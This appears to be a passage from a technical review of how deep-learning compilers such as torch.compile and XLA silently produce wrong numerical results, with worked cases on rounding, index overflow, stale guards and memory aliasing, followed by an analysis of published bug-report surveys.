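XLA had a similar gap in its hyperbolic tangent for complex numbers. The hyperbolic tangent of 44 is 1 to within rounding, but on TPUs XLA's code returned 0. For an input this large, the formula divides by a number greater than 2¹²⁶. The TPU divides by first taking the reciprocal, which is then less than 2⁻¹²⁶. Float32 can represent such small numbers only with reduced precision, and the TPU replaces them with zero. Cano and colleagues report that the failure occurs when the absolute value of the input's real part is between 43.67 and 44.36. Their repair, which an AI agent wrote, sets the real part of the result to 1 or −1 once the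 denominator reaches 2¹²⁶. A test suite could contain thousands of ordinary inputs without including one in such a narrow interval.

### Compiler options and number formats

On CPUs, TorchInductor generates C++ and passes it to a compiler such as GCC. Li and colleagues traced two bugs to the GCC option `-funsafe-math-optimizations`, which PyTorch's eager code did not use. The option lets GCC rearrange floating-point arithmetic using rules that hold only for exact arithmetic. For example, a program can round a float64 to the nearest integer by adding 2⁵² and subtracting it again, because float64 cannot represent fractions at that size. This turns 2.7 into 3. With the option on, GCC may cancel the two constants and return 2.7.

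The tests that exposed these bugs combined matrix multiplication with softmax on large values, where small rounding differences matter more. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a different order of addition moves one softmax input by one step, the ratio between two probabilities changes by a factor of e^0.0625, or about 6%. These are same-path bugs because the line that sets the option runs in every such compilation and removing the option adds no branch.

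Compiled code can also go wrong by using the wrong number format. Eager PyTorch has rules for the format of intermediate results, and the compiled code must follow them. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a model multiplied matrices and then took a tangent, and `torch.compile` wrongly converted an intermediate value to float16.

The tangent rises steeply just below π/2, about 1.5708, so a small change in the input can change the result greatly. The tangent of 1.57 is about 1,256, but float16 stores 1.57 as 1.5703125, whose tangent is about 2,067. Float16 represents 0.5 exactly, so converting that input introduces no error. Again, both inputs, 1.57 and 0.5, take the same path through the compiled model.

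In each of the four main cases, a test can execute the faulty code and still get an acceptable answer, so the bug can go unnoticed even when tests cover that code.

### Domain errors and their repairs

A domain error occurs when a program applies a function to an input where the function has no finite real value. The immediate cause is often an earlier rounding. *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues) ranks numerical bugs among the most prominent defects in deep-learning programs and gives NaN as one of the values they can produce. Three operations cause many of the domain errors in model code.

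| Operation | Typical source | Result | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of 0 | A probability that rounded to 0 | −∞ | A small added constant, clipping or log-sum-exp |
| Division by 0 | A standard deviation or vector length of 0 | ∞ or NaN | A small constant added to the denominator |
| Square root of a negative number | A variance that rounding pushed below 0 | NaN | Clipping at 0 or a different formula |

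Classifiers often take the logarithm of 0, because training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the softmax inputs are 0 and 200 and the first class is correct, even a softmax that subtracts the largest input first has to compute e⁻²⁰⁰, which float32 rounds to 0. The computed logarithm is then −∞, although the true value is −200 to within rounding.

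Adding 10⁻⁸ to the probability gives a logarithm of −18.4, which is finite but far from −200. In float16 even this fails, because 10⁻⁸ rounds to 0. Clipping the probability so that it can't fall below 10⁻⁸ also gives −18.4, and it interferes with training. Training adjusts parameters according to how the loss responds to small changes in them. When the probability is below the limit, the clipped value stays constant, so this term stops contributing to the parameter updates.

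The log-sum-exp method avoids the problem by never computing the probability. With m as the largest input, it uses the identity

log pᵢ = xᵢ − m − log(e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(xₙ − m)).

One term inside the logarithm is always e⁰, or 1, so the logarithm's argument can't be 0. For the inputs 0 and 200, the result is 0 − 200 − log(1), or −200.

Negative variances come from a common shortcut, which computes variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. In float16, take the numbers 100 and 101, whose variance is 0.25. Their squares are 10,000 and 10,201, which float16 stores as 10,000 and 10,200. The sum rounds to 20,192, so the mean of the squares is 10,096. The mean of the two numbers is 100.5, and its square rounds to 10,104. The computed variance is therefore −8, and its square root, the standard deviation, is NaN.

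Clipping the variance at 0 removes the NaN but gives a standard deviation of 0 instead of 0.5. If the model divides by the standard deviation, as many normalization layers do, it needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by 0. It's better to compute the variance by averaging the squared distances from the mean. Both distances are 0.5, so the variance is exactly 0.25. Clipping and added constants, like ReLU in tensor code, involve no branch, so coverage can't show whether any test needed them.

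PyTorch's documentation recommends normalizing or clamping extreme inputs and checking for infinities and NaNs with `torch.isfinite()`. The check matters most before linear algebra, where PyTorch relies on external libraries whose behavior on infinities and NaNs isn't guaranteed and which may return more of them, raise an error or crash the program.

Domain errors also complicate differential testing. As Cano and colleagues point out, NaN does not equal itself, so two implementations that both return NaN appear to disagree. But two infinities compare as equal, which can hide a bug if the finite values that led to them differed.

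### When is a difference a bug?

Compiled models seldom match their originals exactly. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled three image classifiers with three compilers on a CPU and a GPU and ran 100 inputs through each version. In all 18 combinations, the largest difference in output was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and no predicted label changed. Most such differences are harmless for ordinary inputs, but Chen and colleagues also showed that they can be exploitable.

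Testers usually set a tolerance. Feng and colleagues report a result only if it differs from the eager result by more than 0.001 and by more than 1%. By this standard, replacing the float16 sum of 0.99951 with 1 counts as acceptable rounding. If the program then applies `floor`, the results are 0 and 1, and the same replacement counts as a bug. Whether a compiler's rewrite counts as a bug therefore depends partly on what the program does next.

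The size of an error is also a poor guide to whether it is a bug. NVIDIA's GPUs have a fast mode for float32 multiplication, TF32, which uses only the first ten mantissa bits of each input. According to PyTorch's documentation, even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change it in this mode. An entry of 0.1 would become 0.0999756, an error of about 0.000024, which is the same amount XLA should have returned as the residual of 0.1. The TF32 error is documented behaviour, and PyTorch leaves the mode off by default for matrix multiplication. Losing the residual in XLA was a bug because the program was explicitly written to compute it.

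Developers may also treat very large differences as legitimate. In *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), Naziri, Kim and colleagues reported a PyTorch computation whose CPU and GPU results differed by about 1.07 billion. The developers rejected the report, attributing the gap to expected floating-point differences between LAPACK and cuSOLVER, two linear algebra libraries. Naziri and colleagues disagree and cite it as an example of a rejected report that was not a false alarm.

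The developers' explanation is plausible for some inputs. The inverse of the nearly singular matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + δ) has 1 + 1/δ as its largest entry. If δ is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next float32 number, that entry is 8,388,609. If δ is one step larger, 2⁻²², the entry is 4,194,305. A single rounding step changes the answer by more than four million. According to PyTorch's documentation, its solvers and inverses may silently return incorrect results for matrices like this, and the results may vary between devices. But the same difference on a matrix far from singular would suggest a real bug, so a developer has to examine the input to tell which case applies.

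PyTorch's developers have also debated whether to prevent such differences at their source. The forum post on FMAs acknowledges that PyTorch never promised identical results from compiled and eager code, but recommends disabling FMAs in most kernels because a single skipped rounding can turn 1 into infinity. One reply argues that the mistake lies in computing a product with ordinary rounding and then expecting an FMA to cancel it exactly, not in the FMAs themselves. The reply is right that each FMA is at least as accurate as a separate multiplication and addition. But users of `torch.compile` don't choose where the compiler inserts FMAs, so they can't easily avoid the mistake.

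Instead of comparing compiled code with eager code, a tester can measure each result's distance from a more precise calculation. This works well for polygamma, where the compiled result is the less accurate one, and for the FMA example, where float64 gives 1 and the compiled code gives infinity. For the softmax sum, however, the compiled result is more accurate than the eager one. In the XLA case, the outcome depends on how the tester builds the reference. If the tester runs the whole program in float64 and drops the conversions to float16, the reference also returns the buggy result, 0.

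Someone therefore has to decide which roundings are part of the program's intended behavior before choosing a reference. An explicit conversion to float16 is clearly intended. For roundings inside a sum or an exponential, the developers who read the bug reports often decide. Feng and colleagues filed six reports of wrong results from `torch.compile`, including the one about the softmax sum. PyTorch's developers fixed one, confirmed four others and closed the sixth as "not planned".

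## Bugs from wrong assumptions, traced through the code

Some bugs come from compiler code that assumes something about its inputs that isn't always true. The compiled program may then, for example, overwrite an array element it should have left alone. That result is clearly wrong, whereas it can be debatable which of two answers is right when they differ only by rounding. These errors are often too large for any sensible tolerance to hide, but tests can still miss them because most inputs satisfy the assumption.

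### A remainder that could be zero

FUEL, a fuzzer by Yang, Chen and colleagues (*May the Feedback Be with You!*, 2025), found a bug in TorchInductor. The program that triggers it pads a tensor by one element on every side, flattens it, splits it in half and subtracts one half from the other. For one element of the output, eager execution gave −1.7754 and the compiled program gave −2.3608.

TorchInductor tried to fuse the padding, flattening and cutting, and assumed that a value was always positive. The value came from a modulo operation, which returns the remainder of a division and so can return 0. This value was almost certainly a position in the tensor, because the modulo operation is part of the arithmetic that works out which element to read, although Yang, Chen and colleagues refer to it as the value of the tensor.

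The padding formula suggests how a remainder of 0 could do damage. The program uses reflection padding, which mirrors each row at its ends, so that a, b, c, d becomes b, a, b, c, d, c. Counting from 0, position i of the padded row takes its value from this position of the original row:

3 − |3 − |i − 1||

For i = 0 the formula gives 1, which is b. After the program flattens the tensor, the compiler has a single position p in one long list instead of a separate counter for each column. It recovers i as the remainder when p is divided by 6, the length of a padded row. If remainders were always at least 1, i − 1 could never be negative, and the compiler could drop the inner absolute value. Without that absolute value, i = 0 gives 3 − |3 + 1|, or −1. For most rows, position −1 is the last element of the previous row in memory, so the kernel reads a valid number from the wrong place and keeps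 running.

If this explanation is right, padding by 2 would hide the bug, because the formula would then contain |i − 2|, which the compiler can't simplify even if it assumes that i is at least 1. The compiler would apply the same rule to |i| and |i − 1|, removing the absolute value from both. This is harmless for |i|, which equals i even when i is 0, but gives the wrong result for |i − 1| when i is 0. Every element passes through the same instructions in the generated kernel, but only the elements with a remainder of 0 come out wrong.

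The bug has a public vulnerability number, but an engineer who relied on the public description would search correct code. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, PyTorch's `PairwiseDistance` operator gives incorrect results "when eager is used". The bug's finder, shaoyuyoung, attributes the wrong results to `torch.compile` in a note also titled *CVE-2025-46148*. The note is right, because a run of the reported program in float64 agreed with the eager result. `PairwiseDistance` was only the last step of that program, and the version that ends in a subtraction fails without it.

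Index arithmetic had caused an earlier bug in TorchInductor. PyTorch's *workaround for indexing formulas with negative terms* deals with formulas in which valid simplifications made a number negative, so that integer division in Triton gave wrong results. Python rounds −1 divided by 4 down to −1, whereas many lower-level languages round it towards 0. Loose wording may add to the confusion. *Lower affine modulo by powers of two using bitwise AND* (Bondhugula, 2025) quotes documentation for MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, that describes modulo results as "always positive". The accurate term is "non-negative", because the result can be zero, which is the case that TorchInductor's bug involved.

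### Positions that repeat after 256

In JAX, `x.at[idx].set(v)` returns a copy of the array `x` with the value `v` at position `idx`. For TPUs, XLA implements this write by numbering the array's positions from 0, comparing every number with `idx`, and putting `v` wherever the two match.

Cano and colleagues report that XLA gave the labels the same integer type as `idx`. A signed 8-bit integer holds only values from −128 to 127, so with an 8-bit index, the label after 127 is −128, and the labels return to 0 at position 256. In an array of 300 elements, positions 5 and 261 both have the label 5, so a write at index 5 also overwrites element 261.

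A write at index 50 is harmless because the next position with that label would be 306, past the end of the array. Only indices 0 to 43 have a second match. In an array of 200 elements, a write at any index from 0 to 127 is harmless because no label occurs twice, even though the labels also wrap around to negative numbers.

The program can supply `idx` after compilation, so the compiler takes the same path whether `idx` is 5 or 50. The kernel also executes the same instructions, since it compares every label in both cases. Arrays of 200 and 300 elements go through the same rewrite.

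An AI agent repaired the bug by widening any index type narrower than 32 bits before XLA creates the labels. Coverage of the repaired compiler can show whether a test used a narrow index, but a test with an 8-bit index and 200 elements would cover that branch and still pass on the faulty version. To expose the bug, the test also needs an array of more than 256 elements and an index that matches a second label.

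TorchInductor also narrows integers. On CPUs, it works out the range of values each 64-bit index formula can take, then converts the formula to 32 bits for speed. PyTorch's *indutor*, a code change whose title misspells "inductor", gives a formula for which the range calculation failed. For i from 0 to 256 and j from 0 to 513, the formula computes 513i + j + 262,400, divides by 512 and rounds down, then takes the remainder on division by 513.

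TorchInductor calculated the remainder's range from its values at the two ends, as if the remainder rose steadily with i and j like an ordinary division. At the lower end, the quotient is 512 and the remainder is 512. At the upper end, the quotient is 770 and the remainder is 257, so the calculated minimum is larger than the calculated maximum. The true range is 0 to 512, because the remainder drops to 0 when the quotient reaches 513.

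Yu (2026), in *Fix assertion in inferAffineExpr for mod with range crossing modulus boundary*, repaired a very similar mistake in MLIR. The code assumed that a short run of consecutive numbers always has consecutive remainders. That is true of 1, 2, 3 and 4 divided by 6, but 5, 6, 7 and 8 leave remainders of 5, 0, 1 and 2. An assertion caught the inconsistency, so the compiler stopped instead of silently passing the mistake into later steps.

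### A cast that the compiler skipped

A cumulative sum replaces each element of a list with the total up to that point. If every element is the same constant c, the result is c, 2c, 3c and so on. XLA saves work in this case by multiplying c by 1, 2, 3, … instead of adding. Cano and colleagues describe a program for which this shortcut gave wrong answers. The program fills an array with a constant, converts it from float32 to 32-bit integers and back, then takes the cumulative sum. Converting to an integer drops the fraction, so 1.75 should become 1.

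| Constant | After both conversions | Correct sums | Sums from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.75, 3.5, 5.25, 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

To find the constant, XLA looked back through the chain of conversions and checked only that the types at the start and end matched. Both were float32, so XLA used the original constant and ignored the integer step in between. This relied on the assumption that converting a number back to its original type also restores its original value.

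XLA follows the same path for 1.75 and 2, and the generated code does the same multiplications for both. Unlike the index in the previous example, the number is part of the program, so the compiler can read it, but none of the compiler's decisions depend on whether it has a fraction. The repair applies each conversion to the constant in turn before XLA uses the shortcut. This calculation changes 1.75 to 1 without a branch that distinguishes fractions from whole numbers, so coverage of the repaired compiler might not distinguish the two inputs either.

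Unlike in the case of the lost float16 residual, the graph itself is wrong here, so an engineer who inspected it after the rewrite could see the mistake. The first element is off by 0.75, which a comparison with eager execution would also expose under any ordinary tolerance. However, a tester might not have a program with this unusual combination of steps.

### State that the graph leaves out

Besides tensor operations, the result of a PyTorch program can depend on ordinary Python values, global settings and what earlier calls did. `torch.compile` relies on guards to detect changes in any of these. PyTorch runs a cached graph if all its guards hold; otherwise, it looks for another cached graph or compiles a new one. Reuse is safe only if the guards cover every assumption the compiler made when it built the graph.

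Li and colleagues describe a compiled model that returned wrong values because the guards did not track a counter. The model contains a tensor with the elements 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and a counter that starts at −1. Each call adds 1 to the counter and returns the element at that position. Six calls should return the six elements in order, but the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because PyTorch reused an outdated graph on the last two calls.

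The first four calls are harmless, so a test that stopped there would pass. Any test that compiles the model and runs it once would also pass, and according to Li and colleagues, most existing fuzzers for deep-learning compilers work this way.

On the faulty model's fifth call, PyTorch evaluates the guards, finds that they hold and runs the cached kernel. It follows the same steps for a model whose counter never changes, where reusing the graph is correct. Coverage of the compiler shows nothing new in either case, because a cached graph needs no compilation. The bug is a missing branch, a guard on the counter that would have failed at the fifth call, though this branch belongs in code that PyTorch generates while the program runs.

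Li and colleagues list other properties that guards have failed to check, including the shapes of input tensors. Nested tensors, for example, pack sequences of different lengths together. If the guards don't check the length of the longest sequence, PyTorch can apply a graph built for short sequences to longer ones.

Context can also change the meaning of an operator. PyTorch's `TorchDispatchMode` lets a program intercept operators and substitute others. In an example from Li and colleagues, a program uses it to replace addition with multiplication, then runs a compiled model that computes x + x. When x = 3, the right answer is 9, but `torch.compile` did not capture the substitution and returned 6. The bug does not show when x = 2, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. The compiled model is a single addition, so both inputs take the same path through it, and the compiler does the same work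 for both.

In another case, `torch.compile` treated an operation that changes PyTorch's random-number state, such as a call to `torch.manual_seed`, as dead code and deleted it. Compilers routinely delete operations whose results are unused, which is safe for a multiplication. A call that sets the random seed returns nothing the model needs, but it determines every random number that follows. Deleting it is harmless if the model draws none. The compiler has no branch that distinguishes operations with side effects from those without, so it can treat the seed call and the multiplication the same way.

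### Two tensors, one block of memory

PyTorch stores a tensor's elements in a flat block of memory and separately records how to read them. This record includes a stride for each dimension, which is the number of places to move in memory for one step along that dimension. A matrix with the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 normally occupies six consecutive places. Its strides are 3 and 1, because the next row starts three places later and the next column is one place later. Programmers call a tensor laid out this way contiguous.

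PyTorch transposes the matrix without moving any data. It returns a view, a second tensor that reads the same block of memory with strides 1 and 3. Tensors that share memory are called aliases. An in-place operation, which PyTorch marks with a trailing underscore as in `add_`, writes to the shared block, so the change appears in every alias that includes the altered locations. The `expand` operator creates a view that repeats an element by setting a stride to 0, so several positions in the tensor refer to the same memory location.

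In-place operations make optimisation difficult because a compiler can't safely reorder or merge steps that overwrite each other's inputs. `torch.compile` therefore replaces in-place operations with ones that produce new tensors, which is called functionalization. It must then give every alias the new values, so it needs a complete record of which tensors share memory.

Li and colleagues describe a compiler bug involving `unfold`, which returns a view of a tensor's overlapping windows. If x contains −1, 2, −3 and each window has two elements, the view y contains (−1, 2) and (2, −3). Because y shares x's memory, replacing y's elements in place with their absolute values should also change x to 1, 2, 3. The compiled code failed to account for the shared memory, so it changed y but not x. If x had contained 1, 2, 3, the result would have been right, because taking absolute values would have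 changed nothing. The compiler's work and the kernel's instructions don't depend on the signs of the numbers, so a test with 1, 2, 3 would cover the same code as one with −1, 2, −3 but miss the bug.

A related bug involved an in-place change to a view made with `expand`. Li and colleagues report that the compiled program modified only the first element correctly, so a test that checked only that element would pass.

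A report in Red Hat's issue tracker gives full numbers for another case. A function takes x, a transposed view filled with ones, adds y to it in place, and reshapes the result. Each element of y is added to two elements of x.

| Element of y | Eager result | Compiled result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5410 | 2.5410 | 4.0820 |
| −0.2934 | 0.7066 | 0.4131 |
| −2.1788 | −1.1788 | −3.3576 |

The eager results equal 1 + y, and the compiled results equal 1 + 2y to within rounding, so the compiled program apparently added y twice. The error disappears under two other `torch.compile` settings that skip TorchInductor, so the fault is in TorchInductor. Reshaping a transposed tensor usually requires a copy, and the results would fit a program that stored x + y in x, then filled the copy by calculating x + y again from the updated x. The second calculation would be correct only if x still held its old values.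 When y = 0, the compiled code takes the same path, but both versions return 1.

Other bugs come from wrong assumptions about strides, which make code read memory in the wrong order. If a kernel assumes that its input is contiguous and receives the transposed matrix from above, it reads the rows as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) instead of (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). The shape is right, all the values come from the matrix, and the kernel executes the same instructions as for a contiguous matrix. A single-row matrix would hide the bug, because transposing it leaves its elements in the same order. Li and colleagues found that such layout bugs in `torch.compile` occur because the compiler changes a layout either without updating the strides and other records that describe it or without checking whether the next operator can accept the new layout.

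XLA had a similar bug on TPUs, in code that sorts the columns of a tall, narrow matrix and keeps the top few entries along with their original row numbers. A TPU processes data in 128 parallel lanes. For a matrix of 1,024 rows, XLA gave each lane eight rows, spaced 128 apart, so that place m of lane l held row 128m + l. After sorting, however, it calculated the row number as m + 8l, which would be right if each lane held eight consecutive rows. For place 2 of lane 3, the correct row is 259, but this formula gives 26. The two formulas agree only for the first and last rows. Cano and colleagues add that the code laid out the lane numbers along the wrong dimension. With only 128 rows, each lane would hold a single row, and both formulas would give l.

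### Contracts between passes

Each of these assumptions amounts to a condition that a programmer could have written down.

| Bug | Unwritten condition | When software could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection padding | The remainder is never 0 | During compilation |
| Write with an 8-bit index | The index type can hold every position in the array | During compilation |
| Cumulative sum | The casts leave the constant unchanged | During compilation |
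| Cached graph | The counter has the value that the graph relies on | On every call |
| In-place change to a view | The compiler knows every tensor that shares the memory | During compilation, with guards for the inputs |

The cumulative sum in XLA and the cached graph in PyTorch both had checks nearby, but XLA compared types when it should have compared values, and none of PyTorch's guards tracked the counter. A check during compilation takes little time, but a guard adds time to every call, so developers have a reason to keep the list of guards short.

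A harder problem is that the person who writes a pass may not know the condition exists. The condition often concerns someone else's pass or the behaviour of the hardware. Cano and colleagues observed this when they used AI agents to write fixes for XLA. They report that, with clear specifications and human review, the agents rarely made local mistakes such as off-by-one indexing, unsafe narrowing of types or missing boundary checks. The agents failed mainly on undocumented assumptions shared between passes, or on unwritten hardware contracts that only a maintainer knew.

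This distinction is useful, although it comes from practice and isn't backed by error counts. The 8-bit labels are a local mistake that anyone can see by comparing the type with the length of the array. Seeing why the hyperbolic tangent returned 0 instead of 1 requires knowing how TPUs divide, because the formula itself looks correct. Cano and colleagues recommend turning such knowledge into explicit preconditions for passes, verifiers for the compiler's graphs and assertions that a machine can check.

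Unchecked conditions also cause false alarms. XLA's reduce operation takes an initial value, which must be 0 when summing a tensor, but XLA does not reject other values. Suppose a fuzzer generates a test that sums 1, 2, 3 and 4 with an initial value of 10. An implementation that adds the numbers one by one returns 20. Another might split them into two halves, start each at 10 and return 30. The difference looks like a miscompilation, but the test is invalid because the initial value is not 0. When Cano and colleagues' agents find such a case, they correct the fuzzer instead of filing a bug report.

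An unchecked assumption can also be safe if an earlier pass guarantees it. So when the agents find a failure by feeding artificial input directly to one of XLA's low-level passes, they have to construct a complete program that produces the same pattern before they count the failure as a bug. A change to the earlier pass can break that guarantee. XLA's code once relied on a loop not returning to the same part of the output. An update then began to fuse convolutions with reductions in a way that made the loop do so, and a customer's results collapsed.

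## What surveys of bug reports have found

Individual cases show how a compiler can return wrong numbers without taking a different path, but not how common such bugs are. Most counts come from public bug reports. PyTorch, TensorFlow, XLA and many related projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an issue. If developers agree that the software is at fault, they usually fix it with a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before merging. Researchers have used these records to count bugs by type.

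### From bug reports to counts

Researchers collect issues or merged fixes, remove those unrelated to the kind of bug they are studying, and read the rest closely. They then label each bug with a symptom, such as a crash or a wrong result, and a root cause, which is the mistake in the code.

In *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022) studied 1,000 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, MXNet and DL4J. They searched merged pull requests for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault", then read 1,250 of them to find 250 bugs in each framework. The equal numbers make it easier to compare the kinds of bugs in each framework, but readers can't tell from this sample which framework has the most bugs.

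Two of the authors labelled the bugs independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.35 on the first 5% of the bugs, rose to 0.8 after a training session, and then stayed above 0.95. The later figures show that the two authors had learned to apply the same definitions, but another team with different definitions could still sort the same bugs differently.

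Crashes were the most common symptom, with 514 bugs. In another 243 cases the framework kept running but behaved incorrectly, and 188 bugs prevented users from building or installing it. The other 55 caused slow performance or hangs, or had no recorded symptom.

Faulty algorithms, data types and tensor shapes caused 111 of the 243 cases of incorrect behaviour. Chen, Liang and colleagues put only 34 of the 1,000 bugs in a category for numerical issues, and 21 of those caused incorrect behaviour. This category also includes mistakes such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, which would be wrong even in exact arithmetic. They may have classed some losses of precision as data-type bugs instead. Still, rounding and overflow seem to have caused only a small part of the incorrect behaviour that developers had fixed in these frameworks by 2021.

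### Frameworks, compilers and users' programs

An early survey of numerical bugs, by Di Franco and colleagues in 2017, covered numerical libraries rather than deep-learning frameworks. In 2021 Shen and colleagues studied three deep-learning compilers, TVM, Glow and nGraph. Li and colleagues, whose own survey covers `torch.compile`, count 151 of the 575 bugs in the 2021 study, or 26%, as producing wrong output. Because the three compilers take a complete graph of the model as input, Shen and colleagues could not observe the mistakes that `torch.compile` makes while it builds a graph from a running Python program.

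Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, looked only for silent bugs. They collected 1,168 closed issues about Keras from TensorFlow's tracker. Three reviewers checked each issue and accepted the 77 that described a bug that the developers had acknowledged and fixed, that someone had reproduced, and that did not stop the program. Many of the other issues were users' mistakes or bugs that nobody had reproduced, so the 7% accepted is not the share of Keras bugs that are silent.

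Wrong calculations were the largest group, with 23 of the 77 bugs. In one of them, Keras gave batches of different sizes the same weight when calculating the average loss it reports after going through the data. For a batch of two examples with an average loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9, it reported 9.5 instead of about 9.67. The calculation is correct when all batches are the same size, so a test that divides its data evenly would pass.

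Another ten bugs changed a model when a user saved or reloaded it. In one example, a small classifier was right on all its inputs after training but on only half of them after reloading. Not all the "silent" bugs in this survey produced wrong numbers. Fifteen involved displayed messages, including one that made a progress bar print hundreds of thousands of equals signs, and four made programs slower or used too much memory.

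Surveys of users' programs count bugs in those programs, not in the frameworks they use. Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 400 numerical bugs in programs that define and train models. If such a program takes the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero, the mistake is in the user's program, because the framework computes the logarithm correctly. The 397 reports of numerical bugs in GPU programs that Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues examined also cover software other than frameworks. These numbers show that numerical bugs are a common problem for programmers, but they can't be used to estimate how often PyTorch or XLA returns a wrong result for a correct program.

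It is sometimes unclear whether a bug is the user's or the framework's. In one of Tambon and colleagues' cases, a user passed Keras a variable as the learning rate, which controls how much training changes a model's parameters. The user later set the variable to 0, but training kept changing the parameters. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that one could blame the user, because Keras provides another way to vary the learning rate. They counted it as a framework bug partly because neither the documentation nor a warning ruled out this use.

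### Wrong results from `torch.compile`

The most detailed survey of wrong results from one compiler is Li and colleagues' study of `torch.compile`. They searched PyTorch's issue tracker and found 2,542 closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that contained the compiler's name. They removed 581 feature requests or calls for help and 379 issues that did not concern a bug in `torch.compile`. Of the remaining 1,582, they removed 1,329 that described symptoms other than wrong results, such as exceptions, crashes or memory leaks, which left 253.

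That left 253 reports of wrong output. Li and colleagues dropped 93 of these because developers had not confirmed them, 34 because they duplicated other reports, and 10 because the root cause was unclear. The final sample contained 116 bugs.

The intermediate figures are rough because they still include duplicates and unconfirmed reports. In them, wrong output was the symptom in 253 of the 1,582 issues about bugs in `torch.compile`, or 16%. Among the 138 `torch.compile` issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the last year of the period, 57, or 41%, concerned wrong output.

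Li and colleagues compare the 41% with the 26% from Shen and colleagues' study and conclude that wrong output is a particularly critical problem in `torch.compile`. But the 41% covers only urgent bugs, whereas the 26% covers bugs of all priorities. The 16% is more comparable to the 26%, and it is lower. The high share among urgent bugs suggests that PyTorch's developers consider wrong output more serious than most other symptoms, not that `torch.compile` produces it more often than older compilers do.

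Li and colleagues sorted the 116 bugs by which part of the compiler's work went wrong. Operator-related bugs accounted for 44 of them (37.9%). In 21 of these, the compiler made a mistake when replacing an operator with simpler ones or merging several operators. In the other 23, it generated faulty low-level code, as it did for the polygamma function.

Memory-related bugs made up 33.6% of the bugs in the survey. They include the survey's largest single group, 25 bugs in the handling of in-place operations. In 17 of those, the compiler failed to track which tensors shared memory. The failure usually occurred only when the program applied an in-place operation to a tensor that shared memory with another one. Another 14 bugs involved the layout of tensors in memory.

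Graph-related bugs accounted for 23 of the bugs in the sample (19.8%). In 18 of these, the compiler captured the user's program incorrectly, for example by leaving out a step it did not support. The other five involved reusing an outdated graph. The ten remaining bugs in the sample concerned number formats, options for other compilers such as GCC, and faults in external libraries.

Most of these are semantic bugs. Li and colleagues attribute 13 of the code-generation bugs to numerical instability or mismatched precision. They place another six, which occur when operators are transformed, in a category that combines numerical instability with overly aggressive optimisation. Adding the three bugs in number formats and the five in compiler options gives at most 27 numerical bugs, or 23% of the sample. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the aggressive optimisations would have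 been wrong in exact arithmetic too.

The triggers also differ. Each of the 23 code-generation bugs needed only one operator to trigger it, but thirteen needed extreme inputs and ten needed boundary cases, such as a particular parameter value. A test suite that called every operator once with ordinary numbers could have missed them all. Of the 21 bugs in transforming operators, nine needed a particular sequence of operators, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an exponential.

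### Frontends and retained state

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed bugs in TorchDynamo, the front end of `torch.compile`, in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*. They read closed issues from July 2024 to June 2025 that developers had labelled as TorchDynamo problems and linked to a fix, and kept 123 bugs. Language models wrote a structured summary of each bug and proposed categories, which two of the authors reviewed.

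Crashes again dominated, with 88 bugs. Only 28 bugs made the compiled program behave differently from the eager one without crashing, and seven caused timeouts. The most common root cause, with 24 bugs, was mishandling the context in which code runs, such as global variables and exception handlers. Another 18 bugs involved guards. Some guards were too strict and forced needless recompilation, while seven bugs came from missing or incomplete guards.

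In *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026) searched for bugs in which something the compiler keeps from one call, such as an outdated graph, makes a later call go wrong. They found 135 candidate reports about PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore. Removing irrelevant reports, duplicates and reports of expected behaviour left 26 bugs (21 in PyTorch, four in JAX and one in TensorFlow). They reproduced all 26 on the affected versions.

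In 17 of the bugs, the framework reused compiled code after the conditions for its use had changed. For example, a PyTorch program first ran a compiled function that added 6 and 3, and correctly got 9. It then ran a second function, which had the same code structure but multiplied its inputs, and got 9 again instead of 18. In the other nine, the compiled code was still usable, but later calls used old values or structures with it.

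Checking only a model's output would miss some of these bugs. In one case, a user ran a compiled model without gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust the parameters, and then ran it again with gradients enabled. The second call returned the right output but no gradients for the parameters. A test that compared only the outputs of compiled and eager execution would pass, but training would not update the affected parameters.

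### Tile programs and tensor bindings

Other surveys cover lower layers of the software stack. A tile program, such as one written in Triton, describes a GPU computation in terms of blocks of a tensor, called tiles, and the compiler assigns the tiles to threads and memory.

*Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) began with 43,255 issues from eight projects, including Triton, XLA and the relevant parts of PyTorch and TVM. Only 3,283 were closed and appeared to be confirmed. Searches for bug-related words and labels reduced these to 892, of which 579 had a documented fix. Removing duplicates and irrelevant issues left 401 to label by hand. The researchers dropped another 100 because the cause was unclear or the user had made a mistake.

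The remaining 301 bugs were mistakes in generating code from valid tile programs. Nearly half, 147, involved data types or the implementation of operators, and 58 involved memory. The symptom was a crash in 175 cases. In another 109, the kernel finished but gave an incorrect result, and 67 of these bugs involved data types or operators. The other 17 bugs made kernels hang or waste resources.

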